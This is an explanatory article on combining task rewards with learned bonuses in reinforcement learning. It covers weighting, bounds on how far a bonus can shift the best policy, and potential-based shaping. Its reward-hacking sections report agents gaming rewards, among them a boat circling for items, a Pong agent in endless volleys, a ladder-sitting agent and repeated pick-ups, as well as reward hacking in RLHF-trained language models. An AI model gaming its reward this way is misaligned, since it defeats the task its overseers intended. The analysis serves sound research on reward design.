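# Adding a learned bonus to a task reward: when the bonus overrides the task and when it is overridden

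## Task rewards, bonuses and the classifiers that supply them

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chat assistants all learn at least partly this way. Often the reward is the sum of a task reward and a bonus. The task reward defines the job, and might be given for points in a game, a memory module seated in its slot, or a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The bonus is added to speed up learning or to encourage behavior that the task reward leaves out, and in many systems a second neural network computes it. This can fail in two ways. The agent may pursue the bonus and neglect the job, or it may learn the job exactly as it would have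 without the bonus.

### Policy, return and update

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a charger on its right. Touching the charger gives a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while every other step gives a reward of 0. The robot's position is the state. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an untrained robot might step left or right with equal probability.

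The return adds up the rewards of an attempt and counts later ones for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the charger returns 0.9² = 0.81. A robot that first takes one step the wrong way needs five steps, and its return drops to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

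The robot learns from these differences through policy updates. Each update uses an attempt's advantage, which is how much better the attempt did than expected. If the robot has been averaging 0.5, the direct walk has an advantage of +0.31, and the update makes each of its steps more likely. An attempt that never reaches the charger has an advantage of −0.5, and its steps become less likely.

The same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the model itself. As Yang and colleagues note, the reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, and developers commonly set γ to 1.

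### Why anyone adds a bonus

If the corridor were ten thousand steps long, a robot that steps at random would not touch the charger in any reasonable time. Every attempt would return 0, so the average and every advantage would also be 0, and the update would change nothing. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls a reward sparse when it arrives only after a long sequence of specific actions, and dense when it follows almost every action. Its example of sparse reward is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves between rooms collecting keys and other objects. The game's rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, and learning algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward in games of this type (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*).

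Language models also struggle to learn from sparse rewards, and adding a bonus does not always help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model star-shaped graphs with ten arms of ten nodes each, and rewarded it only for a complete path from the centre to a named tip. The model's success rate started at zero and stayed there under ordinary training. Three methods designed for hard problems did no better, including one that adds a bonus for progress. That bonus scores each step by how much it changes a second model's chance of finishing, so it is zero if the second model never finishes. When Prakash and Buvanesh substituted second models that could solve about 65% and 85% of the graphs, between half and three fifths of the step scores became non-zero, but the trained model still failed, often producing repeated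 characters. Mixing easier graphs into the training set worked without any bonus.

Helpful bonuses are hard to write by hand. Aubret and colleagues give the example of navigation, where rewarding an agent for getting closer to the goal requires knowing the length of the shortest path, and computing that already solves the problem. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, points out that a robot working from camera images typically needs a perception system even to determine whether it has done the task. These difficulties make a trained network appealing.

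### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine the two rewards is to add them at every step:

r = r_task + β · r_bonus

The weight β multiplies the bonus. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) write in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly fix β by hand, although results are highly sensitive to it and the best value varies between environments and between phases of one training run. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead multiply the bonus by λ and the task reward by 1 − λ. This is equivalent to setting β = λ/(1 − λ), because multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change the best policy.

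A value of β means little without the scale of the bonus it multiplies. Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns, because the raw bonus varies greatly between games and over time. They then add the result to the game score, so their apparent β of 1 applies to the scaled bonus.

How often the agent can collect the bonus matters as much as its size. If a poster of a charger hangs where the robot starts in the short corridor, a network that recognises chargers might give a bonus of 1 at the real charger, 0.2 for each step spent facing the poster, and nothing in between. Walking to the charger is then worth 0.81 in task reward plus 0.81β in bonus. Facing the poster forever is worth β times 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + …, or 2β. Once β exceeds about 0.68, the best policy for the combined reward is to stay facing the poster, even though the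 bonus at the real charger is five times as large as the bonus for each step there.

### Four kinds of learned bonus

Learned bonuses differ mainly in what their designers trained the network to do.

A novelty detector gives high scores to situations unlike those the agent has already seen. Burda and colleagues take a network with random, frozen weights and train a second network to reproduce its output on the agent's observations. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar.

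A success classifier learns from examples to estimate the probability p that a state shows the task completed. *SERL* and the earlier *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) use log p as the reward. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) instead apply a cut-off, giving their assembly robot 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Their classifier supplies the task reward itself, so the same type of network can provide either the task reward or the bonus. To be useful as a bonus, the classifier has to produce graded scores that give some credit to states that are not successes. *MURAL* (2021) points out that a reward which only marks successful outcomes is zero everywhere else, and so gives an exploring agent no guidance.

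A discriminator learns to tell behaviours apart and trains alongside the policy. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) train one to distinguish recorded motion clips from a simulated character's movements. Its target score D is 1 for the recordings and −1 for the character, and the bonus is 1 − 0.25(D − 1)², with negative values set to zero. A score of 1 therefore gives a bonus of 1, a score of −1 gives 0, and an undecided score of 0 gives 0.75. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) train the discriminator to guess which of several skills the agent is performing. They replace the task reward with log q − log p, where q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the right skill and p is the chance of picking that skill at random. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is 0 when the discriminator is at chance level and log 9, about 2.2, when it assigns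 the right skill a probability of 90%.

A preference model learns a reward from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They fitted a reward r̂ so that the probability of preferring clip 1 is exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂)), where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the rewards summed over each clip. If r̂₁ is 2 higher than r̂₂, the model predicts that people will prefer clip 1 about 88% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, for pairs of language-model responses. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation before training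 on them.

The formula that converts the classifier's output into a bonus can itself affect how long an attempt lasts. Since log p is never positive, using it as the bonus penalises the agent for each further step, so the agent may get more reward by ending the attempt early where it can. A bonus that is never negative, such as the one in *AMP*, encourages the agent to prolong the attempt.

Much of the literature loosely calls all such signals "intrinsic" rewards. Aubret and colleagues use the term strictly, for a reward that compares pieces of information without regard to what they mean. A novelty detector fits that definition, but a success classifier doesn't, because its training examples show what the finished task looks like. Yu and colleagues class rewards learned from human preferences as extrinsic, while *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025)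 applies "intrinsic" to hand-written rewards for correct formatting. The word "bonus" avoids the dispute, but the difference in information still affects where the bonus leads the agent. A novelty score can lead it towards the task or away from it, whereas a success classifier mostly leads it towards the task and goes wrong in states that resemble success without being it.

### Guidance and added requirements

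Burda and colleagues use their novelty bonus as guidance, to help the agent reach the first points. The game score is the only objective. Peng and colleagues use their style bonus to add a requirement that the task reward leaves out. In their words, the task reward specifies what a character should do, such as reaching a target, and the style bonus specifies how, for example at a walk or a run. They give both a weight of 0.5 in every task.

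A bonus meant as guidance should change how the agent learns the task without changing which policy is best. It fails when it overrides the task, meaning that the best policy for the sum of the two rewards earns less task reward than the best policy for the task alone. A bonus meant as an added requirement should change the finished behaviour. It fails when the task overrides it, as when the character reaches its target in the same ungainly shuffle that the task reward alone would have produced.

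The same result can therefore count as a defect or a success, depending on what the preference is for. *IncentRL* (2026) works through a single decision between two actions. The first earns a task reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of log 4, about 1.39, for departing from a preferred pattern of outcomes. The second earns no task reward but matches the pattern exactly, so it has no penalty. If the penalty has weight β, the totals are 1 − β log 4 and 0, and the best action switches at β = 1/log 4, about 0.72. Below that weight the agent collects the whole task reward and ignores the preference, and above it the agent gives up the whole task reward. The weight should be below 0.72 if the preference is only a hint about where to look, and above 0.72 if it is a condition on acceptable behaviour.

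The two standards are not exact opposites. A requirement can also override the task, as when a character walks gracefully in the wrong direction, and guidance can be too weak to help a stuck agent. A requirement also need not reduce task reward. For example, where two answers are equally correct, a small bonus for brevity can select the shorter one. But the two purposes do call for different tools. Potential-based shaping, a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policies unchanged, suits guidance and for the same reason cannot impose a requirement that conflicts with the task. Yang and colleagues put both purposes under the heading of reward shaping, which they describe as speeding up learning or biasing behaviour without substantially altering the best policy. That description fits guidance well, but it fits a demand for a particular style only where meeting the demand reduces task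 reward very little.

### What changes when the term is learned

A designer can work out what reward a hand-written term gives in any state, even if the term is badly chosen. Yu and colleagues cite, for example, the standard reward for a simulated walker, which combines staying upright, moving forward and a penalty for effort. A trained network's errors are harder to find because they lie somewhere among millions of possible inputs, and training a policy on the network's output amounts to a search for high scores, whether or not they are deserved. *SERL* warns that the agent may discover states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. Such false positives lie mostly away from the training examples, and *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* argues that only negative examples covering the entire state space would rule them out in advance.

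Learning makes this worse, because each policy update can carry the agent further from the data on which the network was accurate. For example, when Christiano and colleagues trained a preference model only on comparisons from the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Fresh comparisons during training prevent this, but they also keep changing the reward while the agent learns from it, which Christiano and colleagues took into account when choosing their learning algorithms. Novelty detectors and discriminators also change during training by design, whereas a formula gives the same reward for the same behaviour throughout.

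Learned terms also have advantages. In the same experiments, people judging a simulated four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The reward learned from their choices worked better than one learned from the task's reward function, which contained a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the scoring rule from bugs and omissions in the environment that let the agent bypass the challenge, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Yang and colleagues describe the best-known case, a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. No trained network supplied that reward,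 so hand-written bonuses can be hacked too.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports a formal definition in which a stand-in reward is "hackable" with respect to the true reward if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the stand-in but strictly lower on the true reward. This condition is weak. As the paper notes, it does not settle whether the policy that training produces will be harmful or beneficial.

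Hacking and overriding often occur together, as they did with the boat, but either can happen alone. A designer who accepts a slower robot in exchange for a gentler one has deliberately let the bonus override the task, without any hacking. Hacking occurs without overriding when an agent does its task perfectly but collects a style bonus through a false positive, so the task reward is no lower but the style requirement is still unmet. Yang and colleagues warn that every shaping term a designer adds gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer ways to do so.

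## Proofs about how large a bonus must be to change the best policy

In the corridor with the poster, the best policy changed once β passed about 0.68. That figure came from comparing two policies by hand, and most tasks have far too many policies for that. *IncentRL*, which gave the earlier example of a preference taking over at a weight of 0.72, proves three results that need much less information. They apply when the added signal always lies between 0 and a ceiling C, the discount factor γ is below 1, there are finitely many states and actions, and the signal stays fixed while the agent learns. The paper presents the proofs as standard arguments about bounded rewards and claims no new general theory.

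*IncentRL* subtracts its signal as a penalty. The versions below add it as a bonus, and the same steps work for both. Let J(π) be the expected task return of policy π, and let B(π) be its expected discounted total of bonus before weighting. The best policy for the combined reward maximises J(π) + βB(π). Because the bonus lies between 0 and C at every step, B(π) is at least 0 and at most

C + γC + γ²C + … = C/(1−γ)

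With γ = 0.99, the ceiling on the total is a hundred times the ceiling on a single step.

### How much task return the bonus can cost

Let π₀ be a best policy for the task alone and π_β a best policy for the sum. Since π_β is best for the sum, it does at least as well there as π₀:

J(π_β) + βB(π_β) ≥ J(π₀) + βB(π₀)

Rearranging gives

J(π₀) − J(π_β) ≤ β[B(π_β) − B(π₀)]

The left side is the task return lost because of the bonus. Both totals on the right lie between 0 and C/(1−γ), so they differ by at most C/(1−γ). The loss is therefore at most βC/(1−γ).

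For a penalty, the two totals on the right swap places, but they still differ by at most C/(1−γ), so the bound is the same. The middle step also shows that the best policy for the sum gives up task return only in exchange for extra bonus, so a bonus that π₀ already collects in full doesn't reduce task return at any weight.

The bound extends to imperfect training. If the learned policy falls short of the best combined return by at most ε, it loses at most βC/(1−γ) + ε of task return. *IncentRL* notes that the proof gives no way to find ε for an actual training run.

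### When the best policy stays the same

The second result compares actions. Suppose every state has exactly one best action for the task. An action's value is the highest task return the agent can still achieve after choosing it. The action gap, Δ, is the smallest difference, across all states, between the value of the best action and that of the next-best action.

Adding the bonus raises the value of each action by at least 0 and at most βC/(1−γ). In the worst case the best action gains nothing and a rival gains the full amount, which leaves the best action ahead by at least Δ − βC/(1−γ). If

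βC/(1−γ) < Δ

then this lead is positive, and the best action remains best in every state. With a penalty, the worst case is that the best action loses the full amount and the rival loses nothing, which gives the same condition.

In the earlier example with one decision, the action gap is 1, C is log 4 and γ is 0. The guarantee therefore holds up to β = 1/log 4, which is exactly where the best action changes. In longer tasks, β can go far above the guaranteed limit before the best policy changes.

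The requirement of a single best action matters because even a very small bonus can decide between tied actions. *IncentRL* gives a case in which two actions both earn a task reward of 1 but incur penalties of about 0.29 and 1.39. Any positive weight on the penalties makes the second action worse than the first. Choosing the first loses no task return, just as a small bonus for brevity loses no correctness when it decides between two equally correct answers.

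*MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents with a bonus for influencing teammates, contains a similar proof based on the margin by which the best policy beats every other policy. That margin is positive only if policies with small random deviations are excluded, because a policy that takes the best action 99.99% of the time earns almost as much as one that always takes it. The action gap does not have this problem.

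The bonus can leave the best policies unchanged even when the condition fails. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves that no bonus weight, however large, changes the best policies in a task of reproducing a sequence, where each further correct symbol raises the task return and never lowers the bonus total.

### When the task reward only breaks ties

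The third result concerns very large weights. Let B_max be the largest bonus total that any policy can collect, and let the task reward lie between −R and R at each step. Comparing π_β with a policy π_B that collects B_max gives

β[B_max − B(π_β)] ≤ J(π_β) − J(π_B) ≤ 2R/(1−γ)

Dividing by β shows that π_β falls short of the largest possible bonus by at most 2R/(β(1−γ)), which shrinks towards zero as β grows. The left side is never negative, so π_β also earns at least as much task return as any policy that collects B_max. In the limit, the agent collects all the bonus it can and uses the task reward only to choose between policies with equal bonuses. If two posters give the same bonus and one hangs beside a coin worth 0.1 in task reward, the agent goes to that one.

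The agent maximises the total over time, which can require a worse first step. *IncentRL* illustrates this with two actions at γ = 0.9. The first action brings no immediate penalty but a penalty of 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of 9. The second brings a penalty of 1 immediately and none afterwards. A large bonus weight favours the second action, even though its first step is worse.

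This limit is the worst outcome for a bonus meant as guidance. It can suit a bonus meant as an added requirement, because the best policy then satisfies the requirement as fully as possible and, within that constraint, does the task as well as it can.

### A worked threshold

Suppose the bonus is β times the probability that a success classifier outputs, so C = 1. The agent starts beside an object that the classifier mistakes for the finished task, assigning it a probability of 0.9. If the agent leaves, it receives no reward or bonus for ten steps, then receives a task reward of 1 on the eleventh step, which ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.99.

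Leaving at once gives a return of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Staying forever gives a bonus of 0.9β at every step, for a discounted total of 0.9β/(1 − 0.99) = 90β. Staying becomes the best policy once 90β exceeds 0.904, at β of about 0.01. At that weight, the bonus at each step is only 0.009, less than a hundredth of the task reward.

The action-gap guarantee stops applying at a much smaller β. An agent that waits one step before leaving earns 0.99 × 0.904 = 0.895, so the action gap is about 0.009. The guarantee requires 100β to be smaller than this, so it holds only for β below about 0.0001. The threshold is this low because the guarantee has to cover the case where one wasted step brings in the largest possible bonus total, 100β, whereas here a wasted step brings in 0.9β. The loss bound is much tighter. Just above the switch, it allows a loss of about 1, and the agent actually loses 0.904.

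Longer horizons make both thresholds smaller. At γ = 0.999, the best policy changes at about 0.001, and the guarantee holds only below about one millionth.

The switch also depends on how the object pays:

| How the object pays | Best policy above the switch | Switch at β of about | Task return above the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every step, without limit | Stay forever | 0.01 | 0 |
| Once, and the agent may then leave | Collect the bonus, then leave | 0.01 | 0.895 |
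| Once, and collecting it rules out the goal | Collect the bonus | 1 | 0 |

If the agent can collect the bonus only once and still reach the goal, a false positive delays it by one step. If it must choose between a single bonus and the goal, the bonus weight must be about a hundred times larger for the bonus to be the better choice.

### Repeated payment, episode endings and unbounded scores

A designer who compares a single bonus with the task reward can therefore underestimate the total bonus by a factor of a hundred. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, saw the effect of repeated bonuses in a small grid game where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One version gave a fixed bonus every time an event such as picking up an object occurred. In all 20 training runs, the agent learned to exploit this, with about 297 pick-ups and a total bonus of 77 per attempt,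 while the task reward is at most 1. In versions that gave the bonus for each event only once per attempt, the agent learned the task.

Episode endings matter because the agent often stops receiving the bonus once it succeeds. In the worked example, reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose the episode continued instead, and the classifier gave the real goal a full score of 1 on every step. Leaving would then be worth 0.904 + 90.4β, against 90β for staying, so no weight would keep the agent beside the object. The classifier makes the same mistake in both versions, but it can change the best policy only when success stops the bonus.

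With a time limit, the bonus can still distort the best policy, but in a different way. Suppose each attempt lasts at most 100 steps and the agent can see the clock. For β between about 0.01 and 0.096, the best policy is to stay for 89 steps, collecting bonus, and then leave to reach the goal on the last step. The discounted task return falls from 0.904 to 0.37, but the agent still completes the task on every attempt, so a designer who measured only the success rate would miss the problem. For β above 0.096, the best policy is never to leave.

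All three results need a fixed C, which rules out some common ways of turning a classifier's output into a bonus. For example, the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), have no upper limit. They rise from 2.2 at p = 0.9 to 9.2 at p = 0.9999, so a small rise in the classifier's confidence, which might be an error, makes the bonus about four times as large. If the bonus in the worked example were β times the log-odds, and the walk to the goal still gave no bonus, an object scored at 0.9 would keep the agent from leaving once β reached about 0.004. For an object scored at 0.9999, a β of about 0.001 would be enough.

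The score log p has no floor, so its penalties can grow without limit as p approaches 0. The penalty in *IncentRL* also becomes infinite if a possible outcome has a preferred probability of zero, so *IncentRL* gives every outcome at least a small preferred probability. A minimum of 0.001 gives C = log 1000, about 6.9, while a minimum of one millionth gives about 13.8 and so halves the weight that the guarantee allows. The choice of minimum also changes the objective, and *IncentRL* advises designers to report it.

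Experiments also support bounding a learned score. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter language model on the scores of a preference model. With raw scores, the trained model had a length-corrected win rate of 0.1% against the model it started from. The win rate was 70.8% when they subtracted a reference response's score and passed the difference through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Clipping the scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave 0%, perhaps because those limits move as the scores rise, so there is no fixed C. The experiments show that very high learned scores can be untrustworthy and can destabilise training. They do not measure a bonus overriding a task, because the learned score was the entire reward apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

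### Learned rewards that mix means with ends

The object in the worked example was a false positive. A learned bonus can also override the task when it rewards a state that really is a step toward success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this in a model with three states.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. On each step there, it can try to move to a middle state, and succeeds with a small probability ε. The middle state has a reward of −1. From there, the agent can stay or move to an end state, which has a large reward M. After the end state, it returns to the common state. The goal is to maximise the average reward per step, without discounting.

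With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on needs about 102 steps per round trip and earns 100 − 1 = 99, an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stays in the middle state averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose that a learned reward is correct for the common state and the end but gives the middle state a reward of x. Staying there earns x per step, and the round trip earns (100 + x)/102, so staying is better when x exceeds 0.99. Raising the middle state's reward from −1 to 1, an error of 2 on a scale that runs to 100, is therefore enough to make the worst policy under the true reward the best under the learned one.

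Marklund and colleagues study a particular source of such errors. The value of a state measures how much reward an agent can expect from there onwards, relative to the long-run average. In this example, the value of the middle state is about 97 higher than that of the common state, because the end is one step away. They consider a learned reward that mixes the true reward with this value, in shares of 1 − m and m:

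learned reward = (1 − m) · true reward + m · value

Dividing by 1 − m gives the task reward plus a bonus equal to the value, weighted by m/(1 − m). With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the agent stays in the middle state once m exceeds about 2%.

Marklund and colleagues' general theorem states that for any share m, however small, the best policy for the learned reward earns the worst possible average if ε is small enough and M is large enough. Their proof in the extended version shows that ε < m/3 and M > 9/m² suffice. For a share of 10%, this means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. The example shows that these conditions are stricter than necessary. Any share is disastrous in some environment, but in a given environment of this kind a small enough share does no harm.

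The theorem is consistent with the loss bound, which makes the loss proportional to the weight, because the bound also depends on the size of the bonus. For average reward, the same reasoning limits the loss per step to βC. At the switch, β is about 0.021 and the score it multiplies ranges over about 99, so the bound allows a loss of about 2.05 per step. The actual loss is 1.97. A small weight can lead to a loss this large because the score is almost as large as the reward for the end itself.

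Ordinary preference learning can produce such a mixture. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people choose between clips based on both the reward in each clip and the prospects at its end, while the fitting method assumes that only the reward matters. If each clip shows a single step, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state model with ε = 0.01, the best policy for that learned reward is the worst one for the person whenever M exceeds about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

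An environment is vulnerable when high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can often occupy states with good prospects but below-average reward. Marklund and colleagues find both conditions in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too restrictive for real learned rewards.

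This result is a problem for using a classifier as guidance, because such a classifier has to give some credit to intermediate states. Potential-based shaping, which the next section covers, avoids the problem by rewarding changes in a score instead of the score itself.

### What the proofs leave out

To use the action-gap condition, a designer has to know the gap, which requires knowing the best achievable task return after every action in every state, and anyone who knew that would already have solved the task. The gap also tends to be small when a wrong step only delays success, and it is zero when two actions are equally good. For most real tasks, a designer can therefore use the condition to understand why a small weight is safer, but not to find a safe weight.

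The experiment in *IncentRL* shows that a weight may be useful even when the guarantee does not apply. In the key-and-door game, a hand-written formula computed a penalty from the agent's distance to the goal, rising from about 2.8 at the goal towards 6.9 far away. With a weight of 0.01, agents reached the goal in 98% of attempts after two million training steps, compared with 90.5% without the penalty. If γ was 0.99, a typical value, the guarantee would require an action gap above 6.9, which is impossible in a task whose reward is at most 1. However, the penalty itself encourages the agent to finish, because it stops when the agent reaches the goal.

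*IncentRL* acknowledges that its evidence is thin. Each average comes from three training runs, with no measure of uncertainty. The experiments compared the penalty only with no penalty at all, so a constant penalty for every step might have worked equally well. Surviving records do not show which version of the code produced the results. In a separate search over weights, the average fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.017 in the fourth, but the search did not test whether those weights were better than a fixed choice. The paper describes a planned comparison of six reward formulas, including a constant penalty and a plain distance penalty, that would address some of these gaps.

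The proofs also describe the best policy for a reward, but training may never find that policy. *MAGIC* acknowledges this about its own result, which it describes as a limit on how far the bonus can shift the objective, not a guarantee that neural networks will converge. Metoyer measured how much the learned policy can differ from the best one.

The agents in that experiment had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grow over time and shrink when the agent meets them. At each step the bonus is the fall in a total, called the drive, which starts at 0.75. The bonuses over an attempt add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so no policy can collect more than 0.75, however often it repeats an action. Discounting does not raise this cap. Metoyer then added an action that resets all the needs to zero.

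An attempt that fails to reach the goal earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that makes some use of the reset, reaches the goal and earns a total return of at least 1.46. The best policy for the combined reward therefore solves the task. But agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-update algorithm, solved it in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset action.

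The failed agents collected more than 90% of the capped bonus, but their total return was about 0.7, less than half of what was available. Their actions stayed close to random, which suggests that they never learned the task, rather than learning it and then preferring the reset. In one setting, agents trained on the task reward alone solved the game in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with the resettable bonus solved it in 1 of 20. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each reset raised the success rate of agents with the bonus to 20 of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3 of 20. Metoyer calculated the routes after the experiments and assumed an agent that can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a small area around them. The best policy under that restricted view remains unknown.

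Selecting the bonus by its results did not prevent the failure. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched over bonuses of the same general form and kept one that helped agents learn. Its total is capped at 0.64. It rewards the first pick-up, the first drop and the first use of a door in each attempt, and only the need for new views recovers after being met. Agents trained with this bonus solved the key-and-door game in all 20 runs. When Metoyer retrained them with a free reset action that was absent during the search, they solved it in 4 of 20.

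## Proofs about bonuses that cannot change the best policy

A small weight can keep a bonus from overriding the task, and so can a form that cannot change the best policy at any weight. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, showed why the second safeguard was needed. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres away, so they added a bonus for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned the bonus on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and received no equal penalty on the way back. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this failure motivated the theorem on which all later work in this area builds.

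### Rewarding changes in a score

The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the following bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent collects the discounted score of the state it enters and pays back the score of the state it leaves. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses are

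γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

and so on. The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next, so after T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In any later state s, the bonus likewise lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so the order of the actions and the best policies stay the same. A weight β only multiplies all the scores, so the result holds for every β.

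A loop of three states shows the difference. Suppose the bicycle can go from A to B to C, and from C either to the goal or back to A. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and γ is 0.9. If each step closer to the goal gives a bonus of β and the step from C back to A gives no bonus, circling forever from A is worth about 7.01β. Going straight to the goal is worth 2.71β in bonus plus 0.81 in task reward. Circling becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 0.19.

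If A, B and C now have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and the goal has a potential of 0, the step from A to B gives a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, the step from B to C gives 0.7, and the return from C to A gives −2.1. After discounting, one lap gives a total bonus of 0.8 + 0.63 − 1.701 = −0.271, and endless laps give −1. Riding to the goal gives 0.8 + 0.63 − 2.43 = −1, and waiting at A forever gives −0.1 per step, which also totals −1. The three choices therefore differ only by the 0.81 in task reward for reaching the goal. The steps towards C still give a positive bonus immediately, which makes the scheme useful as guidance.

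The potential of the last state can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer adds a time limit of three steps and lets the agent keep the potential of whatever state it is in at the end. An agent that rides to C and waits there keeps 0.9³ × 3, or about 2.19, and finishes with a return of 1.19. Reaching the goal returns only −0.19. The standard remedy, from Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero whenever an attempt ends, whatever state the agent is in. Bahrpeyma points out that designers must impose this explicitly on a learned potential, because training may not produce it.

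Using a classifier's score as a potential can stop its mistakes from affecting the agent's choice. In the earlier example, the agent was beside an object that a success classifier wrongly scored at 0.9. As an ordinary bonus, that score kept the agent there even at a small weight. If the score is used as a potential instead, with γ at 0.99 and every state on the way to the goal scored at 0, the agent loses 0.009 for every step it stays beside the object. That adds up to a discounted total of 0.9 if it stays forever, and it loses the same 0.9 at once if it leaves, so the false positive no longer favours either choice.

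The same holds for scores that mix means with ends. Marklund and colleagues showed that adding a state's value, the best return achievable from it, directly to the reward can turn the worst policy into the best one. Yet Ng and colleagues suggest the same value as a good choice of potential.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explained that a fixed potential acts as a first guess about which states are good, which the agent corrects with experience. Some learning algorithms keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Wiewiora proved that an agent with the bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its values for each state s. The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state.

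### What the necessity result claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Apart from rescaling the task reward, any bonus for transitions between states that is not potential-based may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. Later readers have sometimes taken this to mean that every safe bonus must be potential-based, but the proof shows only that no other form is safe in every environment.

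A bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. Examples are the bonus in the sequence-copying task described earlier and any bonus small enough to satisfy the action-gap condition. Both cases require knowledge of the task. The potential-based form is valuable because it requires none, but it permits only a narrow class of bonuses.

### Scores that change during training

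The original theorem does not cover most learned bonuses. It applies only to a bonus that is a fixed function of the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it enters. Novelty detectors and discriminators change as the agent learns, and a novelty bonus depends on everything the agent has seen in training. Most of these networks also reward the agent for being in a state, whereas a potential-based bonus rewards only the change in potential from one state to the next.

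Devlin and Kudenko (2012) removed the requirement that the potential stay fixed. Their bonus at step k is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the version of the score in force at that step. The terms still cancel, provided that the agent pays on leaving a state the same score that it collected on entering. Suppose the score of C is 3 when the bicycle arrives and an update then raises it to 5. If the agent collects on the basis of 3 but pays on the basis of 5, the cancellation fails and the guarantee goes with it.

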